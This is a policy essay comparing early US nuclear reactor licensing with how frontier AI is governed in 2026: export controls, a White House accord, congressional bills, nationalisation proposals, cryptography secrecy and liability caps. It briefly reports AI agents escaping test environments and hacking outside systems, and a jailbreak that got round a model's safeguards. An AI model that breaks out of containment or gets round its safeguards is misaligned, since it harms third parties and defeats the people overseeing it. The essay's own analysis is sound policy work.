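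The most disputed change concerns a principle called ALARA, which requires companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace this requirement with fixed thresholds and to let companies average some workers' doses over several years. Companies can take costs into account under ALARA, so the White House overstated the rule when it complained that plants must release as little radiation as possible, even below natural levels. But a fixed threshold would be easier to apply, and scientists still disagree about the effects of very small doses.

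In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of so many changes. According to the letter, 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents were under revision. It asked for the reasons behind each change and for written objections from NRC staff. These requests are sensible because several rule changes that look safe separately could together remove overlapping protections.

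### Reactors the NRC does not license

Some new reactors do not need an NRC licence. The Department of Energy can authorise research and test reactors under its own safety rules, and the President can let the military run reactors for its own purposes. Both powers are old, but the government now plans to use them much more. In May 2025 Trump told the department to approve at least three test reactors by 4 July 2026. That August the department chose eleven projects from ten companies. Trump also told the military to have an advanced reactor running on a base by 2028.

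Companies can learn from test reactors before they sell commercial ones, as General Electric did at Vallecitos in the 1950s. The department is also used to judging experimental designs. But it inherited the AEC's work of developing and promoting reactors, so a promoter is again deciding whether some privately developed reactors are safe. This matters more if those reactors lead to commercial plants, because Trump told the NRC to consider only risks "not already addressed" when it reviews designs that the department or the military has tested. Ponangi and Lutz point out that some planned military reactors may also send power to the public grid, which would make military and commercial plants harder to tell apart.

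### The dispute over independence

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former NRC chairman. *How The NRC Lost Its Independence*, an E&E News investigation (Camacho, 2026), reports that the White House also began reviewing the agency's draft rules and that Trump replaced its chairman in January 2026. The investigation also found that Energy Department officials joined an NRC steering board that was carrying out the executive order. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that political control will lead regulators to accept greater radiation risks.

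The new chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects these criticisms. In April he told a House hearing that the administration was not attacking his agency (Portuondo 2026, *'Not under attack'*). In June he argued that rapidly growing demand for power required quicker licensing, and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem.

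Stein is right that the NRC was never completely independent. Presidents have always nominated its commissioners and chosen its chairman, and Congress controls its budget. An elected government can reasonably decide how much risk the country should accept. But White House officials who review draft safety rules have much more influence over particular decisions than a president who only appoints commissioners. The Energy Department's place on the steering board is harder to defend, because Congress created the NRC to keep that department's predecessor out of safety regulation.

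The NRC has become faster. On 9 November 2026 it issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas, after an 18-month review. Long Mott was the third advanced reactor project the agency had cleared for construction that year, according to Simon August's *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over* (2026). The NRC said a core team of experts had worked closely with the applicant and finished the safety review a month early. The speed could be due to good organisation or to less thorough checking, and we cannot tell which from the schedule alone. Dow has not yet decided whether to build the plant.

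Congress may soon look more closely at these questions. Democrats won control in the November elections and from January will lead the committees that oversee the NRC. Both parties still want quicker licensing. Finan (2026) reports in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that a House committee unanimously approved six nuclear bills in September, covering hearings, independent technical review, staffing and transparency. Finan thinks such reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence as well as save time.

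## How US control of frontier AI stands, and how its starting point differs from 1954

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a company to get a licence before it builds or releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. But in June 2026 the government used export rules to force one company to withdraw two models, and asked another company to hold back a third. Congress had passed no law for this purpose. In August officials added a voluntary scheme, but in October they still had not published its terms.

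### The order that ruled out licensing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had made a breakthrough in cybersecurity, which includes finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. President Donald Trump ruled that out in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June.

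Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency, which protects secret government networks and spies on foreign ones, would use classified tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The tests measure only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

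Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This promise applied only to the framework. Elsewhere in the order he preserved the powers agencies already had by law, and the Commerce Department already controlled exports. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the framework voluntary in form, but points out that classified tests and a government-run review before release are substantial new procedures.

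### Three models in one month

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, calls the step unprecedented. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for every customer.

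The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen the technique find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Reuters obtained the letter and reported a broader reason, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

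The two accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak would matter more if foreign spies could use it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and officials released no evidence to the public that it was serious. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the department later allowed certain trusted partners access, and on 30 June it ended the controls, which had lasted eighteen days.

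While they were still in force, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 model. It had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. This account comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article by Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning think tank.

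The voluntary framework came last, and an official said in early August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it a month later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments.

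### Is this licensing?

Conner argues that the administration now sets the standards a model must meet, decides who can use it early and chooses when the public can have it. He thinks these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. He also thinks the action against Anthropic made it hard for any other company to refuse a request. He worries about hypothetical cases in which a president uses secret approvals to give one political party early access to a model, or to delay a competitor of a company the president has invested in.

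The administration describes its policy as cooperation. Trump disclaimed licensing in the June order, and in September Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The administration can also fairly point out that it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks and OpenAI waited less than two weeks.

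Conner is right about June and July, when two companies could not release or sell their best models until officials agreed. Two cases are weak evidence of a permanent system, though, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as avoiding blame if hackers misused GPT-5.6. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in the Transformer newsletter issue *The strongest AI bills yet*, also describe approval before release as the administration's "current approach" in December.

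If this is licensing, it lacks most of what Congress built into reactor licensing. A reactor company knew what the AEC had to find before issuing a permit. From 1957 the AEC also had to publish its outside experts' advice and hold a hearing, and three unions' challenge to the Fermi permit reached the Supreme Court. Anthropic received a letter that it says gave no details of the danger, and anyone who thought GPT-5.6 unsafe had no proceeding to join. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts. Conner, who accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, wants something similar, with a temporary power to restrict models, compulsory disclosure and court review.

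### An accord, and bills that would go further

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

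A White House task force is supposed to put these promises into practice. It adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December, its chairs and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes as nonbinding. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Standards for controlling models and reviews by company boards are to follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

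Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. But each company will hire its own auditors, and no company has to stop selling a model because an auditor objects to it. The promises may still have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that Congress will investigate AI companies more closely after November's elections. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

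Members of both houses have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The table shows four of the strongest proposals, as described by Hashim and colleagues and in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

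| Proposal | Main sponsors | Federal power over release | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar | New Department of Artificial Intelligence must approve deployment | For the department's rules to settle |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval needed before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
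| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Government can block dangerous models | Independent organisations |

Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September and unveiled it on the 23rd. It would halt the development of advanced AI until the new department existed and had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it to the public. The bill would also ban "superintelligence", which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Casar said that leaving companies to set voluntary commitments by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Some people who worry about superintelligence have not endorsed the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, for example, praised the sponsors but asked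 for a more measured approach.

The bill's two stages resemble the AEC's construction permit and operating licence. The MONITOR Act would require approval only before release, after the company had paid to train the model. Justice William Douglas warned in the Fermi case that once a company has spent millions, momentum is on its side. An AI regulator that sees a model only at the end would face the same pressure, with far more money already spent.

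The SAFE AI Act would reach further into development. A federal testing centre in the Commerce Department could limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of AI research, which could stop a company from fully automating that research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI took much less time than that to go from GPT-5.6, released in July, to GPT-6.2, which it was selling by November. The act is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

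States have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has debated what to do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers. A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027, and from 2028 it will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

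These laws mostly require companies to publish, report and submit to audits. Companies still decide whether to release a model. But the laws give states a much larger role than states had in reactor safety. None of the three December bills would displace stronger state laws.

### Who held what in 1954, and who holds it now

| | Atomic power in 1954 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Government secret, shared with its contractors | Private companies |
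| Key input | Plutonium and enriched uranium, all federally owned | Computer chips, made and sold by private companies |
| Capital | Mostly federal | Mostly private |
| Customers | No privately generated nuclear power to buy | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Legal permission | Private reactors barred without a licence | Release allowed unless officials intervene |

**Knowledge** has shifted most completely from government to industry. In 1951 the AEC let selected engineers from private companies study its secret reactor data after security checks. Under the June 2026 order, the government asks to see the companies' models and promises to protect their confidential information and intellectual property. Officials have some knowledge of their own in the classified cyber tests, but they need the developer's cooperation to run them on an unreleased model. In 1955 an official could ask the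 AEC's own laboratories about a reactor design, whereas an AI regulator would have to recruit from the companies it regulated or depend on what they told it.

The AEC could also stop a reactor by refusing to lease it fuel. The federal government doesn't own the chips on which American companies train their models. It has some control over them through export controls, but chips have still proved hard to track. In December members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips that had allegedly reached China through another company. Uranium was easier to track because the government leased it out and measured what came back.

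The AEC had to subsidise the early nuclear plants, but AI companies have no trouble raising **money**. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's draft prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. The AEC's entire operations cost $2.7 billion in fiscal year 1964. After a roughly tenfold rise in consumer prices, that is about as much as OpenAI was seeking in one round.

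Strict rules did little harm in 1954 because atomic power had no customers yet. If the AEC refused a permit, the utility built a coal plant instead, and its customers noticed no difference. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, it complained that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Those users had done nothing wrong, and some of them used the models to defend computer systems.

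Delay also has a different effect now. In 1954 Congress lifted a prohibition, but only for companies that got permission. If the AEC took a year to decide, the company waited and the public faced no new risk. Under current law, an AI company can sell a model while officials are still considering it. A licensing law would make the company wait. It would require AI companies to get permission for something they can already do, whereas a reactor licence let companies into a field they could not otherwise enter.

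This changes who is likely to support licensing. Francis McCune of General Electric accepted heavy regulation in 1954 because his company would gain a new business. An AI company gets no new business from a licence, though it may, like Anthropic, prefer clear rules to unexpected letters from the Commerce Department. Congress would also have to decide what happens to models already in use. It didn't face that question in 1954, because no private company was running a nuclear power plant.

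The contrast is only partial. General Electric and Westinghouse already knew a great deal about reactors in 1954, though they had learned it at public expense. The government also has power over frontier AI in 2026. It got two leading models off the market in one afternoon, faster than the AEC ever dealt with the Fermi reactor.

### Objections to the comparison

Sanders has compared the possible harm from AI to the Chernobyl disaster. Gibbons, the critic of the "Manhattan Project mindset", objects mainly to comparisons with nuclear weapons. A history of reactor licensing avoids some of that criticism because it concerns companies selling a useful product under government supervision. But AI also differs from reactors in ways that affect whether a licence would work.

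A trained model is a computer file, so it is easy to copy. By contrast, the AEC could account for plutonium by the gram, and nobody could duplicate a reactor quickly. If a developer publishes its model, as makers of open-weight models do, revoking its licence will not bring the copies back. An American licence also would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The events of June partly answer this objection. Anthropic's customers used Fable through the company's own service, so Anthropic could cut them all off. A licence can work for models offered this way, as long as nobody steals the model file. The objection still holds for open-weight models, so a regulator would have to act before they are published. Nuclear knowledge also spread, as Eisenhower had expected, but control over nuclear material lasted longer than control over the ideas, which is a reason to pay attention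 to chips.

AI hazards are also harder to measure. Engineers in the 1950s could at least estimate the radiation dose from a given accident, but nobody has a similar unit for the danger of a model. In June, the government and the company could look at the same jailbreak and disagree about whether it was a national security threat or a routine debugging task. Testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly, but Anthropic admitted that somebody would probably find one eventually.

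Reactor safety assessment was inexact in 1956. The AEC had few standards and no reliable odds of a disaster, and relied on imagining the worst accident, much as testers now try to imagine the worst use of a model. So a government can license a technology before it can measure the danger, but the AEC's early record is a poor argument for doing so. The AEC could at least keep the first reactors small or far from cities, whereas a popular AI model can be in use across the country on the day of its release.

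The third difference is that a model has far more uses than a reactor. People use the same model to write software, look up symptoms and argue about politics, and an agency that approves it gains some influence over all of these. Conner fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. The AEC had no comparable power over speech, apart from its control of atomic secrets.

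Legislators can reduce this danger by licensing only for specific capabilities, as the June order does with its cyber tests, but this is harder than it sounds. The Sanders-Casar bill forbids "precursor" abilities that include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which experts can test for, but also deceiving humans. Many models already on sale can write a convincing lie, so a broad reading of the deception clause would ban ordinary products.

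A reactor was harmless until its owner loaded the fuel, so the AEC could check it just before the dangerous part began. AI models can do harm while their developers are still testing them. Critics mention this difference less often, but it may matter most for the design of a licence. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. Approval before public release would have come too late to prevent that. Of the three December bills, only the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before its own developer uses it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

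## Public ownership and other forms of state control over AI

Licensing leaves AI development to private companies, but some people want the government to take over part or all of it. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

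The government could take control in at least five ways, and each has a rough counterpart in the history of atomic energy.

| Form of control | What the government would need | Nearest nuclear arrangement | What that achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the companies | All or most of their shares | The monopoly of 1946 to 1954, over plants and materials | Many weapons, no commercial electricity |
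| Holding some shares or a veto | A minority stake, or a right to block certain decisions | The AEC's power to refuse the transfer of a reactor licence | A say in who ran reactors, without buying shares |
| Hiring contractors to run public facilities | Data centres, models and skilled operators | Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos | Bomb material on a huge scale, and a head start for the contractors |
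| Owning or rationing computer chips | The chips, or legal power over who gets them | Federal ownership of reactor fuel until 1964 | Careful accounting and a hidden subsidy |
| Classifying research | Legal power to keep results secret | Restricted Data | Tight secrecy that also kept companies out |

### For and against owning the companies

In his October 2026 column *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman argues that private owners cannot be trusted with a technology this dangerous. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and Ackerman finds it nihilistic to keep building something you believe might do that. He also attacks a bill backed by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.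 Such a threshold does not permit harm below it, but he is right that the companies are trying to influence how much risk everyone else must accept. He calls this a question of sovereignty and says the owners should get nothing.

Other supporters care more about who gets the profits. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, points out that AI companies did not create their training data from nothing. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that the public built AI and should own it. Ownership could also help with safety, because an owner can stop a project long before a model is ready to license.

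Adam Thierer rejects all of this in his June 2026 article for R Street. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that many competing firms will therefore find better ones than a government planner would. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. He expects that under public ownership, companies would spend their effort pleasing officials and the United States would lose its lead over other countries. He most fears censorship, because a government that owned the main AI models could influence what they tell people. He would rather deal with the harms through broad taxes and general rules.

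Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) raises a left-wing objection to public ownership, arguing that AI is designed to cheapen labour and that changing its owner would not change that.

The nuclear monopoly gives Thierer some support, because it produced no commercial electricity. But private companies wouldn't pay for nuclear power either, so public ownership was not the only reason for the slow start. The monopoly's safety record is more worrying. The government's own plants needed no licence, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking them. In December 1949 the Hanford works deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret test, and the public did not find out until 1986. A government that owned an AI project and kept it secret would have the AEC's conflict of interest without the public hearings and lawsuits that exposed that conflict.

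### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Congress accepted this duty in 1946, when it abolished private patents on atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material. If an invention had other uses, the owner kept the patent only for those uses. Owners could apply for compensation to a board of Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) employees. The AEC had to consider how useful and novel the invention was and how much federal money had gone into it, and owners could appeal to a federal court.

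The best-known claim came from Enrico Fermi and his former colleagues in Rome, who had patented a way of making radioactive substances with slow neutrons. Hanford's plutonium reactors depended on this method. The AEC settled with them in 1953 for $300,000, a small sum given the method's value to the weapons programme. The AEC had a strong bargaining position because no private company could legally use the invention to make plutonium, so there was no market price. Few others had much to claim, since the government had paid for most of the important research.

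AI companies would be far more expensive to buy, because investors put a price on them every time they raise money. Sanders proposes a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the equity of the major companies. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* values half of the top seven at around $2.5 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government collects in a year, and calls the tax a euphemism for confiscation. Congress has broad power to tax but has never used it to take half of an industry, and the companies would certainly sue. Licensing avoids most of this cost, because the government usually owes a business nothing for regulating it.

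Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. This is a doubtful basis for seizing companies. The original 1950 law allowed the President to requisition property, with compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. So a president who wanted to nationalise AI companies would almost certainly need a new law, and would have to pay for the companies unless the courts accepted something like Sanders's tax.

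### Shares and contractors

A small stake would cost less. By June 2026 the Trump administration had acquired shares or special veto rights in a dozen companies, including US Steel and Intel, according to R Street. Officials had also reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or part of the profits. Michael Bloomberg, the financier and former New York mayor, warned that Trump's AI ownership plan would make "George Orwell blush" (Roytburg, 2026).

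Thierer's best example is US Steel, where the administration used its special rights to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with similar rights in an AI company could press it to change a model's political answers. The government would also profit when the company sold more, giving it a conflict of interest in deciding whether a model is safe to sell.

The government can hold a veto over companies' decisions without owning shares in them. A veto written into law, like the Atomic Energy Commission's over licence transfers, applies to every company and covers only the decisions Congress has named, while a shareholder can use its influence for almost anything.

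The government could also own AI laboratories and have contractors run them, as the University of California ran Los Alamos. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. The contractor system let the government use scientists and managers it would have struggled to hire, and it worked well for bomb material, where the government was the only customer and knew what it wanted. It worked much less well for electricity. The AEC's reactors at Hallam, Piqua and Elk River, which local utilities ran, all closed early.

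A government could buy a company cheaply by waiting for it to fail. But if the aim is safety, financial failure is an odd trigger for public ownership, since the most dangerous models would probably belong to companies that were still doing well.

### Chips as a counterpart to fuel

Until 1964, every private reactor ran on fuel leased from the AEC. *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study by Mark and Scher (2025), suggests that chips could be the fissile material of the future. A government that owned or rationed chips could decide who trained the largest models without owning any AI company.

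LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes how a president might try this under the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The Commerce Department could reserve scarce chips for companies that met its safety requirements, or order companies that didn't to put other work first. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used other parts of the Act to get more masks and ventilators, whereas rationing chips would use it to limit production. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act, so it would be an unreliable basis for permanent control.

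Chips would be harder to control than fuel was, because private companies make them, mostly abroad. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a utility had to keep going back to the AEC for more, but a data centre can use the same chips for years. Better algorithms also let a company do more with the chips it already has. Rationing chips might delay the next generation of models, but it would do little to restrict the models companies can already run.

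Licence conditions did more than federal ownership to prevent the misuse of reactor fuel. Congress could attach similar conditions to privately owned AI chips, so the government would not have to own them.

### Information that is secret from birth

Congress made atomic information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the main test of that rule came in 1979. The writer Howard Morland had used public sources and interviews with scientists and officials to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article, the Department of Energy sued. It argued that publishing these ideas together for the first time was dangerous, even if each was already public.

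Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication that March. He reasoned that wrongly banning the article would restrict the magazine's freedom of speech, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

No appeals court ever decided whether Congress can make an idea secret when a private citizen works it out alone, but the case suggests that a judge may enforce such a rule if the possible harm is terrible enough. It also shows that a ban can quickly become pointless once others can work out the same thing.

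In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act could already apply to some AI models. If a model explained how to build a nuclear bomb, its developer might be illegally communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had only combined public sources. A company that offers a model through its own service can try to filter out such answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. If a developer publishes the model, filtering is extremely difficult, and the model file itself might count as a nuclear secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers where the threshold lies, but they wonder whether secrecy is still the right tool if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

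The Act does not address models that can hack computers or help make a biological weapon. LawAI ranks it among the less promising existing laws for AI and concludes that a full licensing system would need a new law.

Congress could extend the idea and classify AI research itself, but the First Amendment would make that difficult. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such classification as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think the government could more easily require approval before a company releases a model, because the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.

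The law is unsettled on whether computer code is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal trial judge agreed that his code was speech. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow the ruling.

### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026 the government's attempts to control AI research became public. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared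 China might steal it.

Reports differ on what the companies did. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped in October and the other two in November. Drawing on a Reuters story, it adds that the NSA was considering stricter controls. Under these controls, researchers would need security clearances to continue, the agency would see new code-breaking discoveries first, and companies would have to limit their commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

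On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, but they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

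Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. The silence led to wild speculation online. Bitcoin lost more than 20 per cent of its value.

The government had a good reason to want some secrecy, because publishing a weakness that has no quick fix helps attackers before anyone can protect themselves. The companies agreed to keep the details private. But the clearance plan goes much further than protecting a particular discovery. Many of the companies' researchers are foreign and could lose access to work they wrote. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He also distrusts the NSA's motives, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones.

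VandeHei compares the NSA's handling of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of what it did in this case. The Restricted Data rules were at least public law, with a definition and penalties that anyone could read. Companies could lobby Congress to relax them, as they did before 1954. A private request is much harder to challenge, and its scope is much harder to know.

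Voluntary secrecy has worked before. In 1940, before the government imposed any controls, physicists in the United States withheld their finding that graphite was an excellent moderator. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of, as Mark and Scher recount. But the secret lasted partly because the Germans made that mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, within months of each other, so another laboratory with a good enough model could probably find them too.

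## What governments could offer AI developers in exchange for licensing

Unlike a reactor licence in 1954, an AI licence on its own would give developers nothing they do not already have. Congress could impose licensing anyway, but attaching benefits to the licence might make the law easier to pass and would give companies something to lose if they broke the licence's terms.

### What developers have said they would accept

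OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal regulation eight days apart in June 2026. Neither proposed a licence like a reactor's, which a company must hold before it can start.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be tested before public release at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. In return, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

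Anthropic (2026) accepts more control in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Its rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An outside evaluator would publish a review of each company's risk assessment. If either document showed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a federal agency could fine the company or stop it from releasing more models. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

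This is a power to block, but a company would not have to wait for approval. Anthropic also lists restraints on the agency that Congress could combine. One would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. That would be a serious weakness, because an agency that thought an evaluator too lenient could object only to the evaluator's independence, qualifications, time or access. The AEC's staff could at least reject a company's safety analysis because they disagreed with it.

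Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argues that "regulation should never come from industry". That is a good reason not to let companies write the law, but their proposals still show what they might want in exchange for licensing.

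### A cap on liability

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks for a general limit on what it would owe after a disaster. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", and Anthropic says that obeying federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law. Unlike General Electric in 1957, AI developers have gone ahead without such protection, so the government would probably get less from them in exchange for a cap than it got from the nuclear industry.

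Cristian Trout, a researcher who later joined an AI insurance company, set out the most detailed proposal in two short papers. It has three layers.

Ordinary liability law would still apply to everyday losses, such as the cost of a chatbot's bad advice. Many scholars already want developers to pay for such losses without proof of fault.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a special rule that closely follows the nuclear scheme. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, whether or not it was at fault, and would have to carry insurance up to that cap.

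*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government indemnity program for losses too large to insure. Developers above a set level of computing power would have to join the program and pay a risk-based fee for each training run.

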